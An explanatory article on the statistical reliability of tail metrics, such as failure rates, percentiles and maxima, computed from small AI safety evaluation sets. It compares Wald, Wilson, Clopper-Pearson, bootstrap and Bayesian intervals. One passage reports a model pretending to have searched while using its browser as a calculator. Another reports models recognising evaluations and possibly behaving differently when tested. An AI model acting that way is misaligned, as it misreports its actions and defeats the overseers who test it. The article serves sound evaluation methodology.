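# Statistical Reliability of Tail Metrics Estimated from Small AI Evaluation Sets

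## Tail metrics, confidence intervals and coverage

A tail metric summarizes the worst part of a distribution of scores. In AI safety evaluations, developers and outside testers run a model on a set of prompts, score each response for how harmful or otherwise undesirable it is, and use tail metrics to measure how bad the worst results are. The metric may be the share of responses that fail outright, the 99th percentile, or the average of the worst 5% of scores. It is often estimated from a few hundred prompts and, like any estimate from a sample, has statistical error. A confidence interval expresses that error as a range around the estimate. How trustworthy the range is depends on its coverage, which is how often the procedure used to compute it captures the true value. Procedures that work well for an average can do much worse in the tail, where there is little data.

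### Why evaluators look at the tail

Deployed models answer so many queries that even rare failures occur. By mid-2025, people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, a United Nations University article on a study by researchers at Harvard, Duke and OpenAI. A year later, OpenAI said it had more than 1 billion active users (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). Evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) treat this mismatch in scale as the central problem of testing before release.

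Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that if a model answers a million queries a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful output, it produces one harmful output a day on average. The chance of at least one on a given day is lower, 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 or about 63%, because some days have more than one and others have none. At 2.5 billion messages a day, the same rate would give 2,500 harmful outputs a day. An evaluation of 300 prompts at that rate would show no failures with probability (1 − 10⁻⁶)^300, or 99.97%.

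A small test can also miss failures far more common than that. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that this "calculator hacking" occurred at a rate of 35.2 per 100,000 in production traffic, compared with the 1.7 the researchers had forecast before looking at the production figures. At the measured rate, a random sample of 300 conversations has a 90% chance of containing no instance ((1 − 0.000352)^300 ≈ 0.90). Williams and colleagues note that even a simulation of 1 million conversations is unlikely to contain a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million.

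### The tail metrics on one list of scores

Every tail metric is computed from scores that a judge assigns to each response. The judge may be a person, a classifier or another language model. From here on, a higher score means a worse response. The scale can be coarse. The judge that Angell and colleagues used has five possible scores from 0 to 1, and they counted a response as harmful if it scored 0.75 or above.

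A hypothetical evaluation has 20 prompts in four categories, one response per prompt, scores from 0 to 100, and a failure threshold of 70.

| Category | Scores |
|---|---|
| Fraud | 2, 5, 8, 11, 74 |
| Weapons | 1, 3, 4, 9, 15 |
| Self-harm | 6, 12, 30, 71, 96 |
| Privacy | 0, 7, 10, 18, 22 |

The scores sum to 404, so the average is 20.2, which looks mild. The tail metrics look like this:

| Tail metric | Meaning | Calculation | Value |
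|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | Share of responses at or above the threshold | 3 of 20 | 15% |
| 90th percentile (a quantile) | Lowest score with at least 90% of the list at or below it | 18th of 20 in rising order | 71 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | Average of the worst 10% of scores | (74 + 96) / 2 | 85 |
| Maximum | Highest score | 20th of 20 | 96 |
| Worst-case rate, by category | Failure rate of the worst category | Self-harm, 2 of 5 | 40% |

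CVaR (conditional value at risk) is also called expected shortfall or TVaR. Unlike the percentile, it reflects how bad the scores in the tail are. If the worst response had scored 100 instead of 96, the maximum would have risen by 4 and the CVaR by 2, but the failure rate and the 90th percentile would not have changed. When the chosen share is not a whole number of scores, the last score is weighted by the remaining fraction. For example, the worst 12% of 20 prompts is 2.4 scores, so the CVaR is (96 + 74 + 0.4 × 71) / 2.4 = 82.7.

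Percentiles of short lists also depend on the rule used to calculate them. The 95th percentile here is 74 by the rule in the table, 75.1 if the software interpolates linearly between neighbouring ranks, and 85 if it takes the midpoint between the 19th and 20th scores. The rules agree closely when there are many scores, but in the tail of a small sample, neighbouring scores lie far apart, so the choice of rule alone can move the result by more than ten points.

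The worst-case rate needs careful interpretation because the evaluator picks the worst category after seeing the results. Suppose all four categories had five prompts each and the same true failure rate of 15%. The probability of two or more failures would be about 16.5% in any one category (1 − 0.85⁵ − 5 × 0.15 × 0.85⁴) and about 51% in at least one of the four (1 − 0.835⁴). So the worst category would have an observed failure rate of 40% or higher about half the time, even if all four were equally reliable.

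"Worst-case rate" can also mean the failure rate of the worst single prompt, which the list above can't be used to estimate. With one response per prompt, each prompt has an observed failure rate of either 0% or 100%, and three prompts tie at 100%. The useful quantity is the elicitation probability, which is Jones and colleagues' term for the chance that one sampled response to a given prompt shows the behaviour being tested. Estimating it takes many responses to the same prompt.

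The maximum tends to grow with the sample, so a reported maximum means little without the number of prompts. A failure rate or percentile, by contrast, has a fixed population value that larger samples estimate more accurately. Jones and colleagues address this by relating the maximum to a percentile that depends on the number of queries, which is roughly the 99th for 100 queries and the 99.99th for 10,000.

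### The evaluation set as a sample

A metric's true value is defined only relative to a population. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, assumes that the questions in an evaluation are random draws from an unseen, infinite "super-population" of questions. On that view, the 15% failure rate in the example is an estimate of what the evaluator wants to know, which is the failure rate over all the prompts that could equally well have been on the list.

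An evaluator need not take that view, because the fixed list of questions may be all that matters. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving theory test with published questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, released by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the set, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they must also account for chance in which questions were included. A difference between two models can therefore be significant for benchmark accuracy but not for generalized accuracy. Safety claims are nearly always about the wider universe, since users are expected to enter prompts that are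 not in the test.

Safety teams rarely draw their prompts at random. To provoke failures, they write prompts by hand, generate them with a model, or pick production prompts that have caused trouble before. The population is then something like "the prompts this team might have produced by this method", and its failure rate can be a poor guide to the failure rate in actual use. Williams and colleagues studied kinds of disallowed content whose frequency in production changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. Evaluations built from adversarially selected prompts predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Rerunning a random sample of real conversations with the new model predicted it correctly 92% of the time.

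One solution is to define the population explicitly. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generate prompts from a probability distribution that they construct from the vocabulary of a separate language model. Their sampling probabilities therefore have an exact meaning, but they apply to artificial prompts, and Eshra and colleagues caution against treating them as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

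A model may also recognise that it is being tested, and no sampling scheme for handwritten tests fixes this. Williams and colleagues asked a model to tell evaluation transcripts from ordinary traffic. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each type of traditional evaluation as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of production conversations. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the evaluation measures the wrong behaviour, however many prompts it has. A confidence interval does not capture this error because it accounts only for chance variation in sampling from a stated population, not for whether that population was the right one.

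### Prompts, responses and judges

Within a stated population, an evaluation's result can vary with which prompts the evaluator samples, which response the model gives to each, and how the judge scores that response.

Miller separates the first two by writing the score on prompt i as sᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ. Here xᵢ is the average score the model would get on that prompt over many responses, and εᵢ is the luck of the one response it gave. When the score is simply fail or pass, xᵢ is the elicitation probability. For n independent prompts with one response each, the variance of the average score is

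Var(average) = [Var(x) + E(σᵢ²)] / n

where σᵢ² is the variance of εᵢ. Wang calls the two parts data noise and prediction noise. More prompts shrink both. More responses per prompt shrink only the prediction noise: with K responses to each prompt, E(σᵢ²) becomes E(σᵢ²)/K. In Miller's worked example, where elicitation probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, going from one response to two cuts the total variance by a third, going to four cuts it by half, and no amount of repetition can cut it by more than two-thirds.

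The split between prediction noise and data noise can determine the value of a tail metric, whereas for an average it mainly affects how to allocate the evaluation budget. In one hypothetical population of prompts, every prompt has an elicitation probability of 1%. In another, 99% of prompts never produce the failure and 1% always do. The failure rate is 1% in both, so a randomly drawn prompt, asked once, is equally likely to produce a failure in either. An evaluation with one response per prompt therefore cannot distinguish the two populations, even in principle, although the worst-prompt rate is 1% in the first and 100% in the second. The variance is also the same in both, at 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 per prompt. In the first population it is all prediction noise, which repetition would average away, and in the second it is all data noise.

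Many prompts seem to have small elicitation probabilities on real models. Angell and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark with no jailbreak added. When the model always chose its most probable next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each request at the ordinary temperature of 1.0, which allows less probable tokens, 74.0% of the requests drew at least one harmful response. The change in temperature may explain some of the increase, but most of those requests must have had a low, nonzero elicitation probability.

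Language models used as judges add their own error. *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026) reports that judge models agreed with themselves on repeated trials 86% of the time at temperature 1.0, and that different judge models agreed with each other 76% of the time. Disagreement between judges is harder to address because repeating the same judge does not reduce it. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three judge models score 141 items from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance, disagreement about particular items for another 16.7%, and differences between items within a hazard category for 20.8%. The study was small, but the judge-related share was between 68% and 83% when any one judge was dropped.

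In Messing's variance formula, the term for choice of judge has the number of judges in its denominator and does not depend on the number of prompts. Doubling the evaluation set while using one judge therefore leaves that term unchanged.

A judge's errors can also be unbalanced, which badly distorts the estimated failure rate when failures are rare. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a judge by its sensitivity (the share of real failures it flags) and specificity (the share of harmless responses it passes). Suppose the true failure rate is 1%, and the judge flags 90% of real failures and 2% of harmless responses. The judge would flag 0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 2.88% of all responses, nearly three times the true failure rate, and more than two-thirds of those flags would be false. The paper's remedy is to have people label a separate calibration set, estimate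 the judge's two error rates from it, correct the measured failure rate, and include the calibration uncertainty in the confidence interval.

### What a confidence interval promises

The statistician Jerzy Neyman set out the theory of confidence intervals in *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation* (1937). The confidence level describes the procedure for computing intervals, not any single interval. If many evaluators each drew a fresh evaluation set from the same population and computed a 95% interval, about 95% of those intervals should contain the true value. The percentage that contain it is called the coverage. An evaluator with one interval cannot tell whether it contains the true value.

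Coverage can be checked only where the true value is known, so statisticians either calculate it from probability theory or simulate data. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1, simulated 200 evaluations for each rate at each of four sizes, and counted how often each type of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time, so it missed in 7.5% of cases instead of 5%. The 92.5% is an average over rates from 0 to 1, but safety evaluations mostly deal with rates near zero, where this interval is least reliable.

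The usual interval is the asymptotic one, so called because its justification is a theorem about samples that grow without limit. For an average or a failure rate, Miller gives the recipe:

1. Compute the estimate. In the list of 20 scores, the failure rate is 0.15.
2. Compute its standard error, the typical distance between such an estimate and the truth. For an average this is the standard deviation of the scores divided by √n, and for a failure rate p it is √(p(1 − p)/n). Here it is √(0.15 × 0.85 / 20) = 0.080.
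3. Go 1.96 standard errors either way. Here that gives −0.6% to 30.6%.

The 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, 95% of which lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean. The central limit theorem says that the average of many independent draws with finite variance is close to normal, so the recipe requires independent prompts and enough of them for the approximation to hold. Paraphrases of one request are not independent and require a clustered standard error instead. The negative lower end in the example is a sign that 20 prompts are too few. CVaR and percentiles also have large-sample formulas, but these depend on the shape of the tail, which is hard to estimate because few observations fall there.

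The percentile bootstrap avoids formulas. Efron (1979), in *Bootstrap Methods*, introduced the general idea, which is to treat the sample as if it were the population and see how much an estimate varies when one samples from it again:

1. Draw 20 scores at random from the list of 20, putting each back before drawing the next. Some scores will appear twice or more, and others will be missing.
2. Compute the tail metric on the redrawn list.
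3. Repeat many times. Bowyer and colleagues used 10,000 redraws.
4. Sort the results and cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. What remains is the 95% interval.

The interval for the failure rate can be calculated without simulating redraws, because the number of failures in a redraw follows a binomial distribution with 20 trials and probability 0.15. Zero failures has probability 3.9%, which is more than 2.5%, so the lower end is zero. Five or fewer failures has probability 93.3% and six or fewer has 97.8%, so the count first reaches the 97.5% cutoff at six, which is the upper end. The interval therefore runs from 0% to 30%, close to the asymptotic interval but without its impossible negative values.

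Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for averages and reserves it for complicated sampling schemes or estimators. Tail metrics are such estimators, and the bootstrap is appealing for them because steps 1 to 4 are the same whether step 2 computes an average, a CVaR or a 99th percentile. But the method works only to the extent that the sample resembles the population in the features that determine the metric. No redraw of the example list can contain a score above 96, and this limit makes the bootstrap fail for the maximum and can make it less reliable for other metrics far out in the tail. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals for plain success rates on small samples fell short of their stated coverage, much as the asymptotic interval did.

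When applied to a single judge's scores, both recipes estimate that judge's average verdict. If the evaluator wants the interval to cover the verdict of judges in general, adding prompts lowers coverage, because the interval narrows around a value that is off by the judge's own error. Messing found that the coverage of ordinary 95% intervals fell as the number of items grew in data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between pairs of model answers.

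### How few prompts reach the tail

Among N independent prompts, the expected number that land beyond a threshold is N times the probability of exceeding it, as Eshra and colleagues point out in explaining why direct testing runs out of data. For an evaluation set of 300 prompts:

| Part of the population | Expected number among 300 prompts | Chance that the sample contains none |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 5% | 15 | 0.95^300, about 1 in 5 million |
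| Worst 1% | 3 | 0.99^300 = 4.9% |
| Worst 0.1% | 0.3 | 0.999^300 = 74% |

These are averages, and small counts vary a lot. A sample of 300 prompts always has three in its own worst 1%, but the number that come from the population's worst 1% varies. By the binomial distribution, it is zero in 4.9% of samples and six or more in 8.3%. Two teams that each draw 300 prompts from the same source can therefore report quite different 99th percentiles for the same model, even if neither made a mistake. An evaluator would need 15,000 prompts to expect even 15 from the worst 0.1%.

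Neither type of interval can contain a nonzero failure rate when the sample has no failures. Suppose a model's true failure rate is 0.1%. About 74% of evaluations with 300 prompts will then observe no failures. In those evaluations, the asymptotic standard error is √(0 × 1 / 300) = 0, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. The bootstrap gives the same interval because every resample consists of 300 passes. Both methods therefore miss the true rate in at least 74% of evaluations, and the coverage of their nominal 95% intervals cannot exceed 26%.

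## Failure rates: one failure in 313 harmful requests

A failure rate is the simplest tail metric, but its error bars are hardest to get right when there are almost no failures. Angell and colleagues found almost none for one of the five open models they tested on StrongREJECT's 313 harmful requests. They compared a single greedy response, built from the most probable tokens, with 10,000 sampled ones. The Llama-3.1-8B figures in the previous section come from that comparison.

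| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Olmo-3-7B's 0.3% failure rate in one column represents a single failure in 313 harmful requests. In the other column, the same model appears unsafe on more than one request in six.

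### What the two columns measure

The greedy column estimates how often a harmful request gets a harmful answer when the model's output has no randomness. The right-hand column depends on each request's elicitation probability p, because a request shows at least one failure in K responses with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. With K = 10,000, that is 63% when p is 1 in 10,000 and 95% when p is 3 in 10,000. The column therefore roughly counts the requests with p above 1 in 10,000, and a request that fails once in 5,000 tries counts as much as one that fails half the time.

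For this reason, 17.9% is a poor guide to how often Olmo's responses fail. It corresponds to 56 of the 313 requests. The failure rate over all 3.13 million responses could be anywhere from 0.0018% (56 / 3,130,000), if each of those requests failed exactly once, to 17.9%, if each failed every time. A user who asks once at temperature 1.0 faces the average elicitation probability, which is in neither column. Someone who can resubmit a request thousands of times faces a risk close to the figure in the right-hand column.

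*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) kept the temperature and other sampling settings fixed, unlike Angell and colleagues. It ran 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a benchmark built around risk categories drawn from policy documents, with 5 responses per prompt and, in a separate run, with 150. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the share of unsafe responses barely changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, while the number of prompts with at least one unsafe response roughly doubled, from 771 to 1,554. For Gemma 3n E4B, the share stayed at 0.63% while the number of such prompts rose from 84 to 290. Five responses per prompt were enough to estimate the average share of unsafe responses, but far too few to find the prompts that can fail.

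The extra responses can be concentrated on the prompts that seem most likely to fail. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a classifier on the five-response results and used it to rank the prompts that had not yet failed. The top tenth of that ranking contained 25.4% of later failures for Qwen and 18.7% for Gemma, compared with the 10% expected from random selection.

Some evaluators repeat a prompt and keep the majority verdict. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that a single response from Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the majority of 20 runs 92.5% of the time, and recommends at least three responses per prompt. Taking the majority makes the typical verdict more reliable but hides rare failures. A prompt that elicits a failure 10% of the time has an 88% chance of at least one failure in 20 runs (1 − 0.9^20), but less than a one-in-a-million chance of failing in most of them.

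### Intervals for 0 and 1 failures in 313

Rerunning the greedy test on the same requests would give the same result, so its only sampling error comes from the choice of requests. The intervals below assume that the judge's verdicts are correct, but a single wrong verdict could change the failure rate from 0.3% to zero.

The asymptotic interval for a failure rate is called the Wald interval. It contains every rate p within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate p̂, with the standard error computed from p̂. With one failure in 313, p̂ and the standard error are both 0.32%, so the interval runs from −0.31% to 0.94%. With no failures, the interval contains only zero.

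The Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927, repairs this by computing the standard error from the candidate rate p. It contains every p for which

(p̂ − p)² ≤ z² p(1 − p)/n, with z = 1.96.

This is a quadratic inequality in p, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

With no failures, p̂ = 0 and the upper end of the interval simplifies to z²/(n + z²), which is 3.84/316.84, or 1.21%. A rate of 0.5%, for example, is inside the interval because a model with that rate would quite often pass all 313 requests.

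Clopper and Pearson dropped the normal approximation in 1934 and used binomial probabilities directly. Their upper limit is the rate at which x or fewer failures would have a probability of exactly 2.5%. Their lower limit is the rate at which x or more would. For one failure in 313, the two equations are

(1 − p)^313 + 313p(1 − p)^312 = 0.025, which gives an upper limit of 1.77%, and

1 − (1 − p)^313 = 0.025, which gives a lower limit of 0.008%.

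The upper limit falls below the true rate only if the observed number of failures is in the lowest 2.5% of its distribution, and the lower limit falls above the true rate only if that number is in the highest 2.5%. The interval's coverage is therefore at least 95%, whatever the true rate is.

With no failures, the upper equation reduces to (1 − p)^n = 0.025. Many people want only an upper limit and allow the whole 5% error on that side, which gives (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms and approximating −ln(1 − p) as p, which is accurate when p is small, gives p ≈ 2.996/n. This is the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper limit at about 3/n after n trials without a failure. For 313 requests it gives 0.96%, compared with an exact 0.95%. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule for n above 30 to surgeons claiming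 zero complications in their operations.

| Method (95%, two-sided) | 0 failures in 313 | 1 failure in 313 |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0% to 0% | −0.31% to 0.94% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0.96% |
| Wilson | 0% to 1.21% | 0.06% to 1.79% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0% to 1.17% | 0.01% to 1.77% |

The percentile bootstrap does no better than Wald, since its interval also collapses to zero when there are no failures. With one failure, the number of times that failure appears in a redraw is binomial with an average of 1. The probability of two or fewer appearances is 92.0%, and of three or fewer 98.1%, so the upper cutoff falls at 3/313. Wald and the bootstrap both put the upper limit below 1%, while Wilson and Clopper-Pearson put it near 1.8%, so an evaluator could claim a failure rate under 1% only by using one of the first two methods.

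Olmo's result is thus compatible with rates that differ by a factor of more than 200. It also does not clearly separate Olmo from Llama-3.1-8B, which failed on five requests. Because both models answered the same requests, the comparison depends only on those where exactly one of them failed. If Olmo's failure is not among Llama's five, the split is 5 to 1, and two equally reliable models would produce a split at least that uneven 22% of the time (2 × 7/64). If both models failed on the same request, the split is 4 to 0, which equally reliable models would match 12.5% of the time. In the right-hand column, where failures are common, the choice of formula hardly matters. For Olmo's 56 requests, the Wald interval is 13.6% to 22.1% and the Wilson interval is 14.0% to 22.5%.

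The same formulas work for a single request if we count responses instead of requests. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, applied Clopper-Pearson this way to one prompt. At temperature 0.7 they saw no harmful output, so the lower limit stayed at zero. At temperature 1.0 they saw four, and the limits jumped each time one appeared. Even after 10,000 responses, a request with no failures could have an elicitation probability of up to 0.037% (1 − 0.025^(1/10,000)), and ten failures give an interval from 0.05% to 0.18%. Angell and colleagues developed their importance sampling method to estimate such probabilities with fewer responses.

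### Coverage at a true rate of 1%

Suppose the true failure rate is 1% and an evaluator draws 300 independent prompts. The number of failures is binomial, so the exact coverage of the Wald interval is the total probability of the failure counts whose intervals contain 1%.

| Failures | Probability | Wald interval | Contains 1%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99^300 = 4.90% | 0% to 0% | No |
| 1 | 300 × 0.01 × 0.99^299 = 14.86% | −0.32% to 0.99% | No |
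| 2 to 8 | 79.87% | From −0.25% to 1.59% (for 2) up to 0.84% to 4.49% (for 8) | Yes |
| 9 or more | 0.36% | 1.07% to 4.93% (for 9), then higher | No |

The nominal 95% interval contains the true failure rate in only 79.9% of evaluations. Nearly all the misses are in the dangerous direction. The whole interval lies below the true rate in 19.8% of evaluations, the ones that make the model look safest, and above it in 0.4%.

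If the true failure rate is 1%, the expected number of failures in 300 requests is 3. The Wilson interval contains 1% when the observed number is within 1.96 × √(300 × 0.01 × 0.99) = 3.4 of that, or 0 to 6 failures, so its coverage is 96.7%. The Clopper-Pearson interval contains 1% for 0 to 7 failures, so its coverage is 98.9%.

If the true failure rate is 1%, the Wald interval can have better coverage in a slightly smaller evaluation. With 295 prompts, the interval for one failure just reaches 1%, and coverage is 94.5%. With 300 prompts, that interval ends at 0.99%, just below the true rate, and coverage falls to 79.9%.

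*Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001), the classic study of these intervals, examines this erratic behaviour. It reports that at a true rate of 0.5%, Wald coverage climbs to 94.5% at n = 591 and drops to 79.2% at n = 592. The mechanism is the one described above. At n = 592 the interval for a single failure ends below 0.5%, so coverage falls by 15.3 percentage points, the probability of exactly one failure. For any fixed n, coverage tends to zero as the true rate does, because almost every sample then has no failures.

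Textbooks usually warn against the Wald interval unless the expected number of failures is at least 5, or at least 10 in stricter versions. Brown and colleagues object that an evaluator cannot check this condition without knowing the true rate. They also show that the rule doesn't work well, since coverage can be as low as 87.5% with the threshold of 5 and 92.6% with the threshold of 10, even in very large samples.

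Wilson coverage is also low when the true rate is near zero. For large n, it drops to 83.8% at a true rate of about 0.1765/n, the lower end of the Wilson interval for one failure. For 313 requests, that rate is 0.056%. Just below it, the interval contains the true rate only when the sample has no failures, which happens 83.8% of the time. The misses overstate the risk, so they make the estimate less accurate but do not undermine a safety claim.

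For samples of 40 or fewer, Brown and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval with the Jeffreys prior. For larger samples they prefer the Agresti-Coull interval, mainly because it is simple. It adds about two failures and two passes to the data and then applies the Wald formula. When failures are this rare, however, the interval can extend below zero. For one failure in 313, it runs from −0.13% to 1.97%. Their theoretical follow-up, *Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion and Asymptotic Expansions* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2002), finds that the Agresti-Coull interval is the longest of those they compared.

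They call Clopper-Pearson "wastefully conservative" and would use it only where coverage must never fall below the stated level. Bowyer and colleagues also prefer Wilson, for the same reason. But a claim that a model rarely fails depends on the upper limit, and in the Olmo case the Clopper-Pearson upper limit is slightly lower than Wilson's (1.77% against 1.79%). The Clopper-Pearson interval is wider only because its lower limit is further below Wilson's. For safety claims based on zero or one failure, Clopper-Pearson therefore guarantees coverage here without raising the upper limit.

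More recent simulations support avoiding the same methods. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) tested intervals on synthetic scores and on subsets of real benchmark results, with 15 to 100 items. Arawjo recommends Wilson intervals for pass/fail data and strongly advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 items. For rare failures, though, the expected number of failures matters more than the number of items, so a threshold based on items can be falsely reassuring. If a model's true failure rate is 0.3%, 39% of samples of 313 requests contain no failures (0.997^313), and the bootstrap fails on those samples just as it would on 30 requests with no failures.

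### Bayesian intervals and the choice of prior

A Bayesian interval combines the data with a prior distribution, which describes the evaluator's beliefs about the failure rate before the test. The usual prior is a beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b*), because it is easy to update. After *x* failures in *n* prompts, it becomes Beta(*a* + *x*, *b* + *n* − *x*), so the prior acts like an earlier test with *a* failures in *a* + *b* prompts. The central 95% of the updated distribution is a credible interval. Given the prior, the true rate lies inside this interval with 95% probability, which is what people often wrongly take a confidence interval to mean.

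Bowyer and colleagues recommend the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), which treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely. For Olmo's single failure, it gives a posterior of Beta(2, 313) and an interval from 0.08% to 1.76%, close to Wilson and Clopper-Pearson. In their main simulation, this method covered the true rate about as often as it should. That result was partly guaranteed, because they drew the true rates from the same uniform prior, and a Bayesian interval has exactly the right average coverage when the true rates come from its own prior. They also repeated the simulation with other distributions. The method is useful in practice because its interval never shrinks to a single point under a proper prior, and because it extends to clustered prompts or unusual metrics, for which no equivalent of Wilson's formula is readily available.

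With no failures, the upper bound depends heavily on the prior. After 313 clean responses, the uniform prior gives a 95% upper bound of 0.95%, almost the same as the rule of three. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), gives 0.61%. Beta(0, 0), which statisticians also sometimes use as an uninformative prior, puts all the probability on a rate of exactly zero. Brown and colleagues found the Jeffreys limit too low when there are no failures. For 313 requests, the upper end of the two-sided Jeffreys interval is 0.80%, but a model with a true rate of 0.81% would pass every request in 8% of evaluations. Brown and colleagues replace that limit with the Clopper-Pearson limit, 1.17%. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, favour the uniform prior among those meant to be uninformative.

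Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, reject all of these. A symmetric prior puts half its probability on rates above 50%, which nobody would believe about a rare event. Their example is a new contrast agent for medical imaging that caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The old agent caused them in 0.15% of patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% for the new agent. Winkler and colleagues instead choose a prior with an average of 0.15% and a 95% chance that the rate is below 0.75%. This prior carries only as much weight as data from 28 patients, yet it lowers the upper bound to 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the rule-of-three value.

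Winkler and colleagues also argue that an upper bound is not always the cautious choice. One of them had a newborn daughter who tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening programme that had produced about 13,000 correct negatives and no false positives. Using the rule of three's upper bound for the test's false-positive rate gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder, which made the disease look less likely than the 5.3% obtained using the average from a prior based on expert advice. They recommend using all the available information and reporting the whole distribution.

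For a safety evaluation, the obvious source of such a prior is an earlier model's failure rate, but the contrast-agent example shows the risk of using it. If the new model has a fault that the old one lacked, the prior can pull the bound far below what the test supports. Anyone who reports a Bayesian bound after a clean test should state the prior and give the uniform-prior bound beside it, so that readers can see how much of the reassurance comes from the 313 requests.

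## The highest observed score: why the bootstrap fails

The percentile bootstrap misses a nonzero failure rate when the sample contains no failures, but for the highest score a model can produce, it misses the true value with every sample. Peter Bickel and David Freedman published the standard counterexample in 1981, two years after Efron introduced the method. Horowitz (2018) gives it in full in *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics*.

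### A score with an unknown upper limit

Suppose a judge's scores are uniformly distributed between 0 and an unknown upper limit θ. The natural estimate of θ is M, the highest of the n observed scores. M is always too low, and the shortfall has a continuous distribution. If θ is 1, the chance that M falls short by more than z/n is (1 − z/n)^n, which approaches e^(−z) as n grows.

The bootstrap imitates this by comparing M with M*, the highest score in a resample. One draw misses the top score with probability 1 − 1/n, so

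P(M* = M) = 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n.

The probability that a bootstrap resample includes the highest observed score is 64.2% for 20 prompts and 63.3% for 300, and it approaches 1 − 1/e, or 63.2%, as the number of prompts grows. The simulated error is therefore zero in most resamples, although the real error is never zero.

No resample can contain a score above M, so M is the upper end of the percentile interval. The lower end follows from the probability that M* is no higher than the k-th highest score, which is (1 − (k − 1)/n)^n. With 300 prompts, that probability is 4.9% for the fourth-highest score and 1.8% for the fifth, so the 2.5% cutoff falls on the fourth, and the 95% interval runs from there to the highest score. For the list of 20 scores in the first section, the interval is 30 to 96. Since θ lies above M, the coverage is 0%. More prompts bring M closer to θ, but the coverage would still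 be 0% with a million prompts.

The argument requires a continuous score. If a judge has only five possible scores, it will often give the top one, and estimating how often is then more useful than estimating the maximum.

Some software offers a "basic" bootstrap interval, which measures how far the resampled maxima fall below M and adds that distance to M. Here the interval runs from M to M + (M − K), where K is the fourth-highest score. Given K, the three higher scores are independent and uniformly distributed between K and θ. The interval misses θ only if all three fall in the lower half of that range, which has probability (1/2)³, so coverage is 87.5% for any sample of nine or more prompts.

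Bickel, Götze and van Zwet (1997), in *Resampling Fewer Than n Observations*, simulated the equivalent problem for the minimum, using a 90% bound on the lowest possible value. Coverage was 75% with 50, 100 and 400 observations. The same reasoning predicts 75% coverage, because a 90% bound uses the third most extreme value and misses with probability (1/2)², or 25%.

An evaluator can still use the highest score, M, to bound the share of the population that would score above it, without assuming anything about the shape of the distribution. With 300 prompts, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that this share is at most about 1%. It is harder to estimate how far above M those scores would be.

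### The extreme value theorem

The uniform distribution is only one case of a general problem. For averages, the central limit theorem leads to a single limiting shape, the normal distribution. For maxima there are three. Ronald Fisher and Leonard Tippett identified them in 1928, and Boris Gnedenko gave a full proof in 1943. The extreme value theorem says that if the highest of n independent scores, suitably shifted and rescaled, settles into a stable distribution as n grows, that distribution must be one of the three (leaving aside the trivial case where it shrinks to a point). Bücher and Staud (2025), in *Bootstrapping Estimators based on the Block Maxima Method*, use the formula that combines them, the generalized extreme value distribution:

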